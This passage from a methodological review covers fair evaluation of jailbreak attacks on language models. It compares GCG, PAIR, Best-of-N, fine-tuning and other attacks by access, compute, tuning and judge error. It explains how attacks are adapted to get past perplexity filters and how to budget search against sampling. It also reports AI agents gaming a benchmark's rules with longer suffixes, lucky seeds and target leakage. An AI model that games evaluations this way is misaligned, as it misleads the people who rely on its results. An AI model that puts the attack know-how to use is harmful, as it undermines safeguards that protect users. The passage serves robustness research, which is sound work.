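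Text has no agreed equivalent of the pixel limit used for images. The number of changed tokens is a poor measure of how much a prompt's meaning has changed, because one extra word can reverse the meaning and a paraphrase can change every word but keep it. Most people who jailbreak a chatbot also have no reason to hide the change. Papers instead report different combinations of fluency, length, number of queries and running time. A limit on the distance between input vectors works for embedding-space attacks, but not for rewritten requests or for fine-tuning, which doesn't change the input. For fine-tuning, the closest equivalent is probably a cap on lost utility, like the one in TamperBench.

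Comparisons between kinds of attack therefore have to match the attackers' access and spending.

### Which attacks are possible where

| Setting | Adversarial text | Input vectors and activations | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text-only service | Possible, but an outsider has to build it on another model | Impossible | Impossible |
| Fine-tuning service | Possible, with the same restriction | Impossible | Possible, with data the provider accepts |
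| Downloaded weights | Possible | Possible | Possible |

Comparing GCG with PAIR makes sense on a text-only service because both produce text the attacker can type, but the relevant GCG score is the one after transfer. Ehghaghi and colleagues built suffixes on Qwen2.5-0.5B, where GCG succeeded on 99% of requests within ten steps. When they sent the suffixes to Qwen3-8B, as a stand-in for a closed model, the suffixes succeeded on 15%. The transfer rate rose over the first few steps and then levelled off, so a longer search on the small model might not have helped much.

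Boreiko and colleagues used an unusual setup in which the attacker may use the target's weights during the search but can send the model only text. The attacker can't remove the system prompt, edit the chat template or write the start of the reply. An outsider attacking a closed model never has access to its weights, but the provider does when it tests its own model. The results show how well text attacks can work on a service when the search goes as well as possible.

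When the attacker uses a fine-tuning service, the natural comparison for a suffix attack is fine-tuning on data that passes the provider's checks. Qi and colleagues' ten persona examples fit this setting because none of the moderation tools they tried flagged the examples. TamperBench's best of 40 configurations fits less well because a service may not let customers choose all the settings involved. The provider can also change the training itself, for example by penalising changes to the first few tokens of replies.

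When the attacker has downloaded the weights, a study can compare any attacks, as long as each can make full use of that access. A study that keeps a safety prompt in place for GCG but drops it for fine-tuning would handicap GCG for no good reason. The attacker can also feed input vectors directly to the model, so adversarial text loses its main advantage over them, which is that it can be typed.

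### A fluency limit for text attacks

Boreiko and colleagues tried to give text attacks something like the image limit, by requiring every prompt to resemble ordinary text. They counted how often each pair of neighbouring tokens occurs in a trillion tokens of web pages, books, code, scientific papers and Reddit posts. The estimated probability of token $w_n$ after token $w_{n-1}$ is

$$P(w_n \mid w_{n-1}) = \frac{C(w_{n-1}, w_n)}{C(w_{n-1})},$$

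where $C$ is the count. They add 1 to the count of every pair, so that unseen pairs are very unlikely rather than impossible. A stretch of eight tokens contains seven pairs, and its perplexity is

$$\mathrm{PPL} = \left(\prod_{n=2}^{8} \frac{1}{P(w_n \mid w_{n-1})}\right)^{1/7}.$$

A prompt passes if every stretch of eight tokens has a perplexity below 38,276, a threshold that 99.9% of the natural text in the validation data meets.

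Suppose ordinary pairs have a probability of 1 in 100 and strange ones 1 in a billion. A stretch of seven pairs, two of them strange, has a perplexity of $(10^{18} \times 10^{10})^{1/7} = 10{,}000$ and passes. With three strange pairs, the perplexity is $(10^{27} \times 10^{8})^{1/7} = 100{,}000$, and the prompt fails. An attacker can still use rare combinations, but has to spread them out.

Earlier filters measured perplexity with a language model, often the target itself, so the limit differs for every target and the search takes more compute. On 50 requests to Llama-2-7B, an adapted random-search attack succeeded 62% of the time against either kind of filter, but its median compute was 4.5 times as high when the filter used Llama-2's own perplexity. A study with a small fixed compute budget could mistake that extra compute requirement for robustness.

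Boreiko and colleagues adapted five attacks to the limit. GCG shortlists only swaps that pass the filter, and PAIR discards rewritten requests that fail it. The random-search attack, PRS, accepts a swap only if it passes and also lowers the loss, and it draws from the 100,000 most common pairs. These are the average success rates on ten models:

| Attack | What it controls in the prompt | No limit | Limit, original attack | Limit, adapted attack |
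|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random search with a template (PRS) | A template around the request and a 25-token suffix | 89% | 0% | 82% |
| GCG | A 20-token suffix | 28% | 1% | 24% |
| AutoDAN | Text of any length before the request | 22% | 16% | 19% |
| PAIR | The whole request, which it rewrites | 13% | 13% | 13% |
| BEAST | A 40-token suffix | 10% | 9% | 10% |

(The paper prints 0.09 for the original GCG under the limit, but that is the sum of the ten models' rates. Their mean is about 0.01.)

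The filter seems to defeat the two strongest attacks completely when they aren't adapted to it. Once adapted, both recover most of their success and still outperform the attacks designed to write readable prompts. Testing the filter only against unadapted attacks would have led to the opposite conclusion.

The attacks still differ in what they may change under the limit. Random search comes with a ready-made template on both sides of the request, while GCG has twenty tokens at the end, so the gap between 82% and 24% doesn't show that random swaps work better than gradients. When Sitawarin and colleagues held the rest of the attack fixed, random swaps did worse than gradient-guided ones. A fairer test would give GCG the same template or remove it from random search.

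The filter also accepts text that isn't fluent. Adapting random search to the filter lowered the median perplexity of its suffixes on Llama-2-7B from about 12 million to 36,045, just under the threshold, but they still read as nonsense. A stricter threshold that rejects 5% of natural text held random search to a success rate of about 25% on that model. The limit's effect also depends on language. It rejected 0.3% of the harmful requests in English, but 29% of the same requests in German and 69% in Finnish. Pixel limits are somewhat arbitrary too, but they don't depend on language.

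The filter is also only relevant to services. Someone who has downloaded the weights can simply leave it out.

### Units of cost

Counting queries works well for attacks that only send prompts, but it can leave out most of the computation in a white-box attack. *Jailbreaking the Matrix* (Pramanik, Jha and colleagues, 2026) describes a latent-space attack that switches off some of the model's attention heads, the components that pass information between tokens, and then adds a vector to the activations. It needs about two queries per successful request, compared with seven or eight for the strongest rival, but it also runs the model internally about 32 times to find which heads matter. Pramanik and colleagues therefore count "forward-equivalent passes", each equal to one ordinary run of the model over the sequence. Counting queries also understates the computation in GCG, since one step in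 Ehghaghi and colleagues' version runs the model on 128 candidate suffixes.

Running time includes all of this work, but it depends on the hardware and the quality of the code. BEAST normally stops after one minute, but Boreiko and colleagues dropped that limit because it isn't comparable with the other attacks' budgets. Time is still informative when one team runs every attack on the same machines. For 200 requests and ten steps each, Ehghaghi and colleagues needed half an hour to an hour of GPU time for PAIR or fixed templates, and three to ten hours for GCG.

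Memory largely determines whether an attacker can run a method at all. The weights of a 70-billion-parameter model take up 140 GB at 16 bits per parameter, so Pramanik and colleagues split theirs across two 80 GB GPUs. An attacker with only one such GPU would have to store the weights at lower precision or move them in and out of GPU memory. GCG also needs memory for gradients, so it may not fit on a machine that runs PAIR easily.

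FLOPs don't depend on the machine, and they put the attacker's model, the target and the judge on one scale. The usual estimate for running a model with $N$ parameters on $L$ tokens is $2NL$, and computing gradients adds about twice that. On the base version of Tulu 3, fixed templates, PAIR and GCG all broke every request within ten steps, but GCG used 6.4 times as much compute as the templates to break the first half of them.

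The estimate leaves out earlier work, though. A list of jailbreaks copied from the internet counts as zero FLOPs, and both AutoDAN and the random-search attack start from ready-made text. Boreiko and colleagues argue that such text has limited value because developers will probably patch newer models against it. That is reasonable for a hosted service, but a downloaded model never changes, so a template that works on it today will keep working.

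A single dollar figure can combine hardware, API fees and labour, which makes money the most natural unit for a threat model. Lermen and colleagues' figure of under $200, for example, includes generating the training data. But prices change, and an attacker who already owns a GPU pays less than one who rents it. If a study reports FLOPs, GPU type and number of API calls, readers can work out the price themselves.

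### Finding an attack and sampling answers with it

An attacker uses compute once to find a suffix and again to sample each reply. *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) finds that one optimisation step can take up to 100 times as much compute as sampling a 256-token reply. At that ratio, a 500-step search takes as much compute as sampling 50,000 replies, and sampling twenty replies at the end instead of one would add 0.04% to the total.

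It is therefore often wasteful to keep searching until the model's single most likely reply is harmful. In the same paper, attacks that stopped earlier and sampled more replies reached the same success with up to 100 times less compute. The order of the models by robustness also changed. Some of the apparent differences between models in earlier comparisons may therefore come from the habit of taking only one reply. (Repeated sampling also changes what the success rate measures, so it isn't simply a cheaper route to the same number.)

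The search affects how much each sample is worth. Suppose that a plain request gets a harmful reply once in 1,000 tries, and that a suffix raises this to one in five. If the tries are independent, the chance of at least one harmful reply in $k$ tries is

$$1 - (1-p)^k.$$

With twenty tries, the attack succeeds 2% of the time without the suffix and 99% with it. Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026) report a similar contrast in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*. As they drew more samples, success grew slowly (polynomially) for plain requests but exponentially when they added an adversarial prompt. A short search followed by many samples can therefore use a budget much better than either method alone.

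### When fine-tuning becomes cheaper than searching

Fine-tuning uses nearly all of its compute at the start, while a per-request search has to run again for every new question. Which method uses less compute in total depends on how many questions the attacker has.

Suppose that fine-tuning a model costs $12, searching for a suffix costs $0.30 per request, and each reply costs $0.01 (all invented). For $n$ requests, fine-tuning costs $F + ng$ and searching costs $n(s + g)$, where $F$ is the one-off cost, $s$ the search and $g$ the reply. They are equal at

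$$n^* = \frac{F}{s} = \frac{12}{0.30} = 40.$$

| Requests | Fine-tuning | Per-request search |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | $12.10 | $3.10 |
| 40 | $12.40 | $12.40 |
| 100 | $13.00 | $31.00 |
| 1,000 | $22.00 | $310.00 |

The search would use about a quarter as much compute as the other attack if a study tested both on ten requests, but fourteen times as much if it tested them on 1,000.

The break-even point depends on success rates and on how much tuning the attacker does. If fine-tuning works on 90% of requests and the search on 45%, the cost per harmful answer is equal at about 20 requests instead of 40. If the attacker tries 40 fine-tuning configurations before finding a good one, the one-off cost rises to $480, and the break-even point rises from 40 to 1,600 requests. Whether to include those trials depends on the attacker. Someone who develops the attack has to pay for them, someone who follows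 a published recipe doesn't, and someone who downloads an already fine-tuned model pays only for the replies.

Like fine-tuning, a universal suffix or soft prompt has a one-off cost. If it costs $6 to find and nothing to reuse, it is cheaper than the $12 fine-tuning run for any number of requests, and the attacker would choose fine-tuning only if it worked more often or gave better answers. This is another reason not to compare a per-request attack with a universal one unless the study states how many requests the attacker has.

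### Equal budgets and success curves

A fair comparison of attacks has to fix the suffix length, the number of random seeds and the starting text as well as the FLOPs, or count their use toward the compute budget. *Claudini* compares 33 published text attacks at one compute budget and one suffix length, then has AI agents devise better algorithms under the same rules. Late in one run, the agent ran out of real improvements and started to exploit gaps in the rules. It lengthened the suffix, searched for lucky random seeds, and started each attempt from the best suffix of the previous one. These tricks sharply lowered the loss on the training request but didn't help on new requests. Human researchers can leave the same gaps. For example, I-GCG starts from an inherited suffix, and its iteration count doesn't seem to include the compute used to find that suffix.

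*Fair ASR* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) argues against using FLOPs as the common budget because a FLOP count combines resources that have different limits. An attacker can run their own model for hours unnoticed, but every call to a commercial service risks a rate limit, a warning or a suspended account, so two attacks with equal FLOPs can differ greatly in this risk. Outsiders can also count their calls to a closed model, but they can't measure its FLOPs. *Fair ASR* therefore limits the number of calls to the target and records calls to the attacker's own model separately.

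They tested eleven black-box attacks this way, with up to 100 target calls per request. TAP uses a second model to grow and prune a tree of rewritten prompts, while Best-of-N makes random changes to the prompt. On Llama-3.1-8B, TAP led by 60.5% to 43.5% after five calls, but Best-of-N led by 96.0% to 91.5% after 100. Best-of-N never calls an attacker model, whereas TAP made about 50 attacker calls per request in a separate test with at most 20 target calls. Showing both the reversal and the difference in attacker calls requires more than one budget and more than one unit.

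The number of calls to the target model is a sensible budget for attacks on a text-only service, though He and colleagues acknowledge that it omits prompt length, API prices and the work of writing templates by hand. It makes little sense for downloaded weights, where nobody limits the attacker's calls and compute or memory runs out first. A transfer attack uses both kinds of resource, so a study should separately report the FLOPs used on the open model and the calls made to the closed one.

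In either unit, a curve of attack success against budget is more informative than a single final rate. Ehghaghi and colleagues plot the share of requests on which an attack has succeeded against the average FLOPs used. With PAIR, the curves for Qwen3-4B and its safety-trained version, SafeRL, cross. The original model resists better at small budgets and SafeRL at larger ones. The final success rates alone, 98% against the original and 75% against SafeRL, would suggest that SafeRL was safer at every budget.

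Wang, Balashankar and Chandrasekaran (2026), in *Systematic Scaling Analysis of Jailbreak Attacks in Large Language Models*, fit a curve that rises and then levels off to each attack's results. A simple curve of this kind is

$$S(C) = S_{\max}\left(1 - e^{-C/C_0}\right),$$

where $C$ is the compute spent, $S_{\max}$ the ceiling and $C_0$ the scale on which success accumulates. An invented attack with a ceiling of 60% and $C_0 = 1$ reaches 38% at $C = 1$, while one with a ceiling of 95% and $C_0 = 10$ reaches only 9%. At $C = 30$, they reach 60% and 90%. An attacker with a small budget should choose the first attack, but a developer worried about the worst case should test with the second.

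Wang and colleagues found that attacks in which a model rewrites the prompt tend to use compute more efficiently than optimisation-based attacks. Boreiko and colleagues found roughly the reverse, with random search doing best in their tests on both success rate and FLOPs. Part of the disagreement may come from the choice of target model. *Jailbreak Foundry* (2026), which runs 30 attacks in one test system, reports that some models are easier to break with many independent tries and others with a search that uses the model's replies.

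But the target can't be the whole explanation, because PAIR's success rate differed widely between two studies of the same model, Llama-3.1-8B. PAIR succeeded on 4% of requests in Boreiko and colleagues' tests, with up to 60 prompts per request, and on 79.5% in He and colleagues', with up to 100. The larger budget explains little of this gap. He and colleagues report an average of 28.5 calls per request, counting failures as 100, so the successful attacks took only about ten calls on average. Boreiko and colleagues used a safety system prompt, a different attacker model and a different judge, and any of these could matter more than the number of calls.

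## Implementation errors and unequal tuning

Two teams can run an attack with the same name on the same model and get different results because their code differs. Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Evaluators*, describe an extreme case from image classifiers. They scored 102 attacks by how close each came to the best result any of them achieved. One attack, APGD, scored 90.9% with one public library's code and 26% with another's. *AttackBench* (2024), which introduced this benchmark, traces the gap to a default setting. The weaker version restarted the attack five times instead of once, and the restarts used up its fixed number of queries.

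Attacks on language models leave more room for such differences, because the text also has to pass through a tokeniser and a chat template.

### Token sequences that no text can produce

GCG searches over token IDs, but a chat service accepts only text and does its own tokenising. Suppose the vocabulary contains "tea", "pot" and "teapot". The search may find that "tea" followed by "pot" lowers the loss. When the two tokens are converted to text, they form "teapot", which the tokeniser encodes as a single token. The model then receives a different input from the one the search scored.

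Most implementations check for this problem by converting the suffix to text and back, and they reject the suffix if its tokens have changed. *AdversariaLLM* (2025), which presents a toolbox of twelve attacks, points out that this check misses merges at the edges of the suffix. For example, if the request ends in "egg" and the suffix begins with the token "s", the suffix passes the check by itself, but the full text contains "eggs", which may be one token. The toolbox therefore tokenises the whole conversation at once.

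In data from 3,000 GCG runs, the stricter check rejected 56.4% of candidate sequences and the usual one rejected 54.7%. The difference affected 94% of runs, but the data contain only 250 candidates per run, so the stricter check removed about four more from a typical run. In some cases it removed up to 15% more.

The toolbox's tokenisation fixes together raised GCG's success by up to 28% on some models. The stricter filter probably contributed little to the increase. In *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues, 2025), a paper from an overlapping team, replacing the usual filter with a strict one lowered GCG's success on Llama-3.1-8B only from 78% to 77%.

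The whitespace token that opens Llama-2's replies seems to matter far more. It is easy to miss because it disappears when the software converts the reply to text. Beyer and colleagues got a 91% success rate on Llama-2 when the target opening included this token and 63% when it didn't. Sitawarin and colleagues had presented the same token as one of the improvements in GCG++. If leaving it out is an error, part of GCG++'s lead over GCG came from fixing a bug. Any new attack that includes the token will have the same advantage over a baseline that omits it, however good its search is.

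An unreachable token sequence is a valid attack on downloaded weights but useless against a text-only service, so comparisons for text-only services should exclude it. They should also exclude suffixes that contain control tokens, such as the markers that end a user's turn. Beyer and colleagues found that widely used versions of GCG often allow these tokens in the suffix.

### Templates, batches and rounding

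Beyer and colleagues also ran several reasonable versions of the GCG code on Llama-3.1-8B, using the same 100 requests each time. They counted a request as broken if the suffix from any step of the search worked.

| Change to the reference version | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None (Meta's template, strict filter, 16-bit weights) | 77% |
| Template from Hugging Face, a widely used model library | 85% |
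| Usual token filter | 78% |
| Non-ASCII characters allowed in the suffix | 73% |
| Weights stored at 8 bits | 71% |
| No system message | 47% |

With only 100 requests, two independent runs at 77% would often differ by six points, so the smaller gaps could be chance. The drop to 47% is almost certainly not due to chance. Arditi and colleagues found the opposite effect on Llama-2, where their attack worked far better without the system prompt. Researchers who forget the system message can therefore overstate or understate an attack's effectiveness.

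*AdversariaLLM* reports that chat templates in the Hugging Face library sometimes differ from the developer's own, and that some models come with wrong or missing end-of-turn tokens. Some templates also insert the current date, so the same code gives the model slightly different input on different days.

Batching can also introduce errors. To save time, researchers often have a model answer several requests at once, padding the shorter ones to the same length. This should barely change the replies, but with the library's standard function, only 19% of Llama-3.1-8B's batched replies matched its replies to the same requests run one at a time. The toolbox's replacement function raised this to 71%.

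The standard function did worst on R2D2, the model trained to resist GCG. Its batched replies matched those generated one at a time for less than half a token on average, so the first token usually differed. A robustness score based on such replies could reflect the software more than the model. The replacement function's replies matched for 110 tokens on average, though it did slightly worse than the standard function on one other model, Phi-3-mini.

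Rounding can change a model's reply even when the code is correct. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable next token, so it should give the same reply to a prompt every time. In *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, Du, Khan and colleagues (2026) ran the same models and prompts in two common 16-bit number formats, BF16 and FP16. The replies differed for 49–100% of prompts, depending on the model and task.

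Suppose "Sorry" scores 5.001 and "Sure" scores 5.012. FP16 stores these as different numbers, so the reply begins with "Sure". BF16 is coarser, with steps of about 0.03 between neighbouring numbers in this range, so it rounds both scores to 5. The software then breaks the tie and may pick "Sorry". In one test on a small model, 30 of the 59 pairs of replies that differed diverged at an exact tie like this.

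Replies with different words often get the same verdict. On a coding task, one model produced identical text in the two formats for 26% of problems, but its programs had the same test outcome for 98%. On a mathematics task, however, 19% of that model's answers switched between right and wrong. Du and colleagues didn't test attacks, so the effect on success rates is a guess, but rounding probably changes the outcome for individual requests without changing the average much. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) finds that BF16 replies also vary with the batch size and with the type and number of GPUs, and that 32-bit arithmetic greatly reduces the variation.

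Fine-tuning attacks have the same problem, since Qi and colleagues broke two defences partly by swapping the developers' training code for a standard program.

Published results still have some value despite these problems. *Jailbreak Foundry* used AI agents to re-implement 30 attacks and ran each under its paper's own settings. The new success rates were 0.26 percentage points higher on average. This average overstates the agreement, because differences in opposite directions cancel out and because the system made a second attempt only when its first version fell more than ten points short. The typical gap was 5.7 points, and results ranged from 16 points below the published figure to 20 above. The test also favoured results on GPT models, which accept only text, so it provides little evidence about the token-level errors that affect white-box attacks.

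### Tuning effort as a hidden advantage

Even when the code is correct, researchers must still choose many settings, such as the number of candidates per step or the starting text. Researchers who propose a new attack have much more reason to tune it well than to tune the older attacks they compare it with.

The resulting bias can be large. Suppose that two attacks are identical, and that a randomly chosen setting gives a success rate anywhere between 20% and 80% with equal probability. The expected success rate of the best of $k$ random settings is

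$$20\% + 60\% \times \frac{k}{k+1}.$$

An attack run once at an arbitrary default setting has an average success rate of 50%. The same attack reaches 77% if its developers try twenty settings and report the best. If the tuned version is presented as a new method, it leads the untuned one by 27 points, even though the two differ only in how many settings were tried.

Something similar seems to have happened with optimisers for training language models. Researchers had claimed that various alternatives were 1.4 to 2 times as fast as AdamW, the usual choice. Wen, Hall and Ma (2025), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, tuned all the optimisers carefully and found smaller speedups. The fastest were 1.4 times as fast as AdamW on models with 0.1 billion parameters and only 1.1 times as fast at 1.2 billion.

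Default settings can also make some models look safer than others. Beyer and colleagues measured how unlikely various models were to begin a reply to a harmless request for a blog post with the usual target opening, "Sure, here's". Several defended models had an extremely high loss on this opening, probably because their safety training had included similar ones. An attack with the default target is therefore less likely to succeed on these models, even though they may readily comply using different wording.

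### Attacks redesigned by AI agents

*Claudini* gives the best evidence of how much better published attacks could perform. The task was to make a model produce ten tokens drawn at random from its vocabulary, using only a fifteen-token suffix as input. There is no refusal to overcome and no meaning to exploit, so the task measures only how well a method searches. Every method had the same budget of $10^{17}$ FLOPs.

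An AI agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 started with the code and results of 33 published methods. It ran about 100 experiments, each time proposing, writing and testing a new algorithm, then reading the result before the next attempt. For comparison, the researchers tuned 25 of the published methods for 100 trials each with Optuna, a program that uses the results of earlier trials to choose the next settings.

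On Qwen2.5-7B, the best tuned method reached a loss of 1.41 on the targets used for tuning. The agent beat this by its sixth experiment, and its best algorithm reached 0.12. Judging by their size, these losses seem to be averages per token. If so, the probability of the complete ten-token target was typically about 30% with the agent's algorithm and less than one in a million with the best tuned method.

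The tuned methods also overfitted. Their loss on the tuning targets kept falling while their loss on new targets stalled. The losses below are all on new targets. (Two different methods share the name I-GCG. The one in the table is not Jia and colleagues' attack, which appears as "multi-token GCG".)

| Method | Qwen2.5-7B, default | Qwen2.5-7B, tuned | Five models, default | Five models, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
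| I-GCG (the other method) | 4.04 | 2.24 | 3.43 | 2.51 |
| GCG with momentum | 6.18 | 4.36 | 3.85 | 2.74 |
| Multi-token GCG | 6.58 | 5.34 | 3.88 | 3.20 |
| GCG | 7.62 | 5.32 | 4.43 | 3.26 |
| TAO (search only) | 5.16 | 5.55 | 3.26 | 3.46 |
| ADC, a relaxation method | 8.62 | 5.24 | 4.47 | 6.03 |
| Agent's best algorithm | – | 0.27 | – | 1.85 |

Tuned GCG and untuned TAO perform equally well on average, so a paper that tuned only GCG could find no difference between them. With both tuned, GCG is slightly ahead. This result doesn't count against the complete TAO attack, because the researchers removed its refusal penalty, which had contributed much of its success on harmful requests. Tuning on a single model is also risky. With the settings Optuna chose on Qwen2.5-7B, ADC's loss fell on that model but rose on the other four.

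The agent's tenfold lead is also specific to Qwen2.5-7B. Across all five models, its best algorithm averaged 1.85, compared with 2.51 for the best tuned method. On Llama-2-7B, the agent's algorithm scored 4.49, worse than plain GCG at its default settings. The comparison also wasn't perfectly even, because the agent worked on three models in turn, while Optuna tuned only on Qwen2.5-7B but had 2,500 trials in total.

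Most of the agent's progress came from recombining parts of published methods and adjusting their settings. The parts of a much stronger attack were already in the literature, but nobody had put them together. The agent's best algorithm merged two of its own earlier variants of ADC, and 46 further versions of the merged algorithm changed only the settings. Its few new ideas were mostly ways to restart a stuck search. The agent's best loss was 0.12 when it began with the full library and 2.12 when it began with GCG alone.

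The agents' algorithms also outperformed published attacks against safeguards of the kind that developers deploy.

*Claudini* concludes that new attacks should be compared with baselines tuned as thoroughly as the attacks themselves, preferably by AI agents. This would help, but agents differ too much to serve as a fixed standard. On new targets, Kimi K2.6 did about as well as Opus 4.6, while GLM-5.1 did worse than the best Optuna-tuned method. Within eight attempts, GPT-5.5 found a shortcut by putting the target itself into the starting suffix. The researchers excluded that version because it lowered the loss without improving the search.

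### How far to trust a ranking

A ranking of published attacks partly reflects how much work went into each one. *Claudini* gives a rough idea of the size of this effect by reporting average losses for twelve published methods before and after tuning. The same seven methods lead in both cases, so tuning doesn't turn a poor method into a good one. But the gap between the first and last of those seven was 1.20 before tuning, and tuning lowered GCG's loss by almost as much, 1.17. The order of the better attacks is therefore unreliable unless they were tuned similarly.

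Some methods also do much worse outside their own papers. GCG++ and Faster-GCG both beat GCG in their developers' tests, but at default settings in *Claudini* they averaged losses of 6.83 and about 10.8, compared with GCG's 4.43. The task could be part of the reason. GCG++ stops optimizing a target token once it is the model's most likely prediction, which is sensible for an attack but leaves the loss higher than it could be. Unsuitable defaults or mistakes in the re-implementation could also be responsible. The published averages aren't enough to tell these explanations apart.

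A failed attack is weak evidence that a model is safe, because the failure may come from a missing space, a poor default setting or a search that nobody adapted to the model. A successful attack is much less likely to be an accident, provided someone has checked the model's answer and the attacker could really send the input.

### Reporting tuning effort

Tuning every attack on every model would take a lot of compute. In Li and colleagues' tests, GCG at its original size took 49 minutes per request on Llama-2. For one attack on one model, trying 40 settings on 20 requests would take 800 such runs, or about 27 days on the same hardware. At that rate, ten attacks on five models would take almost four years. Requiring this would shut out most university groups, and they would probably respond by testing fewer attacks.

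It takes less compute to tune on a small fixed set of requests and then run only the chosen settings on the full benchmark. Beyer and colleagues propose that new benchmarks include such a set, although they worry that researchers would start to treat results on it as good enough. Shorter searches would save even more compute. Beyer and colleagues found that GCG uses compute more efficiently with far fewer steps than the default, so papers that run it at the default understate its efficiency.

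A study that can't tune every attack equally can at least report how much tuning each one received. For each attack, it could give the number of settings tried, the models and requests used to choose between them, and the success rate both at the defaults and after tuning. A plot of the best result against the number of trials would be even better, because readers could compare two attacks after ten trials each even if one had a hundred. TamperBench, for example, states that it tried 40 configurations per model for each fine-tuning attack and did not tune the embedding attack, so readers can give less weight to the gap between them.

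*Deep Ignorance* compares the effort behind earlier fine-tuning tests of tamper resistance by listing the number of examples, the batch size and the number of steps. One earlier paper reported extensive attacks but gave none of these figures, so readers can't judge how strong its evidence is. The list can overstate the effort an attack needs, because it records the longest attacks that researchers ran, and some ran for much longer than they needed to succeed.

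When an attack fails on a defended model, running the same code on the undefended version can help identify the cause. If the attack fails there too, the problem is probably in the code or settings. If it succeeds, most of the code probably works, but the defended model may still need a different template, target opening or step size.

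## Counting successes when tries are repeated and judges err

An attack with a 60% success rate may have had one try at each request or several hundred. The judge may also have mistaken nonsense for harmful answers more often for one attack than another. Correct code and equal tuning don't fix either problem.

Chouldechova and colleagues set two conditions for comparing success rates. The first is conceptual coherence, which means that the rates must estimate quantities that make sense to compare. A medical trial that compared two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on an old one would fail this condition, however many patients it had. The second is measurement validity, which means that the requests must really be harmful and the judge must correctly identify successes.

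### 392 tries against one

Their main example comes from a 2023 paper by Huang and colleagues. The attack keeps the request unchanged and varies decoding settings such as temperature, which controls how randomly the model picks each token. On Llama-2-13B-Chat, the paper reported a success rate of 89% for this attack and 31% for GCG.

The decoding attack sampled eight replies under each of 49 settings, for 392 replies per request. A scoring model picked the most promising one, and the judge then decided whether it was harmful. GCG ran for 500 steps and got one reply, using its last suffix. The decoding attack's 89% is therefore roughly the chance that at least one of 392 replies is harmful, while GCG's 31% is the chance that one particular reply is. If each reply had a 1% chance of being harmful, the chance of at least one success would be $1 - 0.99^{392}$, or about 98%, which is higher than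 both published figures. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest a closer comparison, which would test 392 of GCG's 500 suffixes and count a success if any worked.

They also reran the experiment with 49 replies per request under every setting. The success rate of a single reply stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures, but the chance of at least one success in 49 rose steadily with temperature. Higher temperatures spread roughly the same number of successes over more requests. For example, if 20 requests in 100 always work and the other 80 never do, 20% of requests succeed after one try and still 20% after 49. If every request works 20% of the time, about 20% succeed after one try, but almost 100% have succeeded at least once after 49.

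The researchers then sent the requests to Llama-2-7B-Chat without any attack, 50 times each, at a temperature of 2.0. At least one reply counted as harmful for 83% of the 160 requests. Chu and colleagues, who wrote these requests, had tested 17 jailbreaks on them with about 50 tries each. The best reached 88% on this model, and most of the others scored below 60%.

The 83% is weak evidence of how dangerous the model is. Many of the requests are harmless, including one for tips on using adult dating apps. Of the ten requests about political activities, only one would clearly break OpenAI's rules if the model complied. Some of the successes at a temperature of 2.0 may also be garbled text that the judge wrongly counted. On Llama-3.1-8B, *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models* found that the success rate of plain resampling peaked near a temperature of 1.0 and then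 fell sharply as the replies became incoherent. Still, the harmless requests inflated the jailbreaks' scores too. An attack that gets 50 tries should succeed more often than 50 tries without an attack, and most of these jailbreaks probably didn't.

### What further tries add

Published attacks differ enormously in how many replies they submit to the judge. *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks* lists typical values:

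| Attack | Replies judged per request |
|---|---|
| GCG | 1 |
| BEAST | 1 |
| AutoDAN | 20 |
| PAIR | up to 90 |
| Best-of-N | up to 10,000 |

(The 100% that Schwinn and colleagues reported for input vectors likewise counted a harmful reply at any of twenty checks.)

In tests from *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks*, GCG succeeded on 25% of requests to Gemma-3-1B and 32% of requests to Llama-3.1-8B with one reply per request. With 50 replies per request, the order reversed, with 73% for Gemma and 65% for Llama.

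The 98% calculation assumes that every request has the same 1% chance, but real requests vary. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) models the variation with a beta distribution, which it fits to a small number of tries per request. The predicted success rate after $N$ tries is then

$$\mathrm{ASR@}N = 1 - \frac{B(a,\, b+N)}{B(a,\, b)},$$

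where $B$ is the beta function and $a$ and $b$ set the distribution's shape. With $a = 1$ and $b = 99$, the average chance is still 1%, but most requests fall below it and a few lie well above. The formula simplifies to $N/(99+N)$, which gives 80% after 392 tries instead of 98%.

The success rate can also level off as tries increase. Best-of-N randomly shuffles letters and changes capitals in a request until a version works. In *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026), it succeeded on 91.4% of requests to Llama-2-7B after 1,200 tries and 98.0% after 3,600, then gained nothing from another 3,600. With one of the defences in the same tests, its success rate levelled off at 58%.

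Researchers who keep all their replies can compare attacks at the same number of tries afterwards. If $k$ of $M$ stored replies are successes, the chance that a random selection of $N$ contains at least one is

$$1 - \binom{M-k}{N} \Big/ \binom{M}{N}.$$

For instance, two successes among ten stored replies give a 53% chance of at least one success in three tries. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026), which uses this calculation, warns that the tries must differ. In one of its experiments, a hundred tries all used the same prompt, at temperature 0 and with a fixed random seed, so the replies differed only because of batching effects. The paper recommends checking for this by dividing the number of distinct replies by the number of tries, which gave 0.97–1.00 in its main experiments.

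*The Great Pretender* (2026) proposes counting an attack as successful only if it succeeds on all $k$ tries, rather than on at least one. If a request works 90% of the time, five tries almost always include a success, but all five succeed only 59% of the time. This stricter count would distinguish a suffix that works once in fifty tries from a fine-tuned model that nearly always answers.

### How judge errors change the measured rate

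A judge makes two kinds of error: it misses harmful replies and it flags harmless ones. Let $\alpha$ be the true success rate, TPR (the true positive rate) the share of harmful replies that the judge flags, and FPR (the false positive rate) the share of harmless replies that it flags. With one try per request, the expected measured rate is

$$\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{ASR}] = \mathrm{TPR} \cdot \alpha + \mathrm{FPR} \cdot (1 - \alpha).$$

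Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two systems both have a true success rate of 50% and the judge is 80% accurate on each, yet the measured rates are 46% and 60%. For the system measured at 46%, the judge must catch 76% of harmful replies and wrongly flag 16% of harmless ones. For the other system, it must catch 90% and wrongly flag 30%. A judge's overall accuracy therefore isn't enough to show that a comparison is fair.

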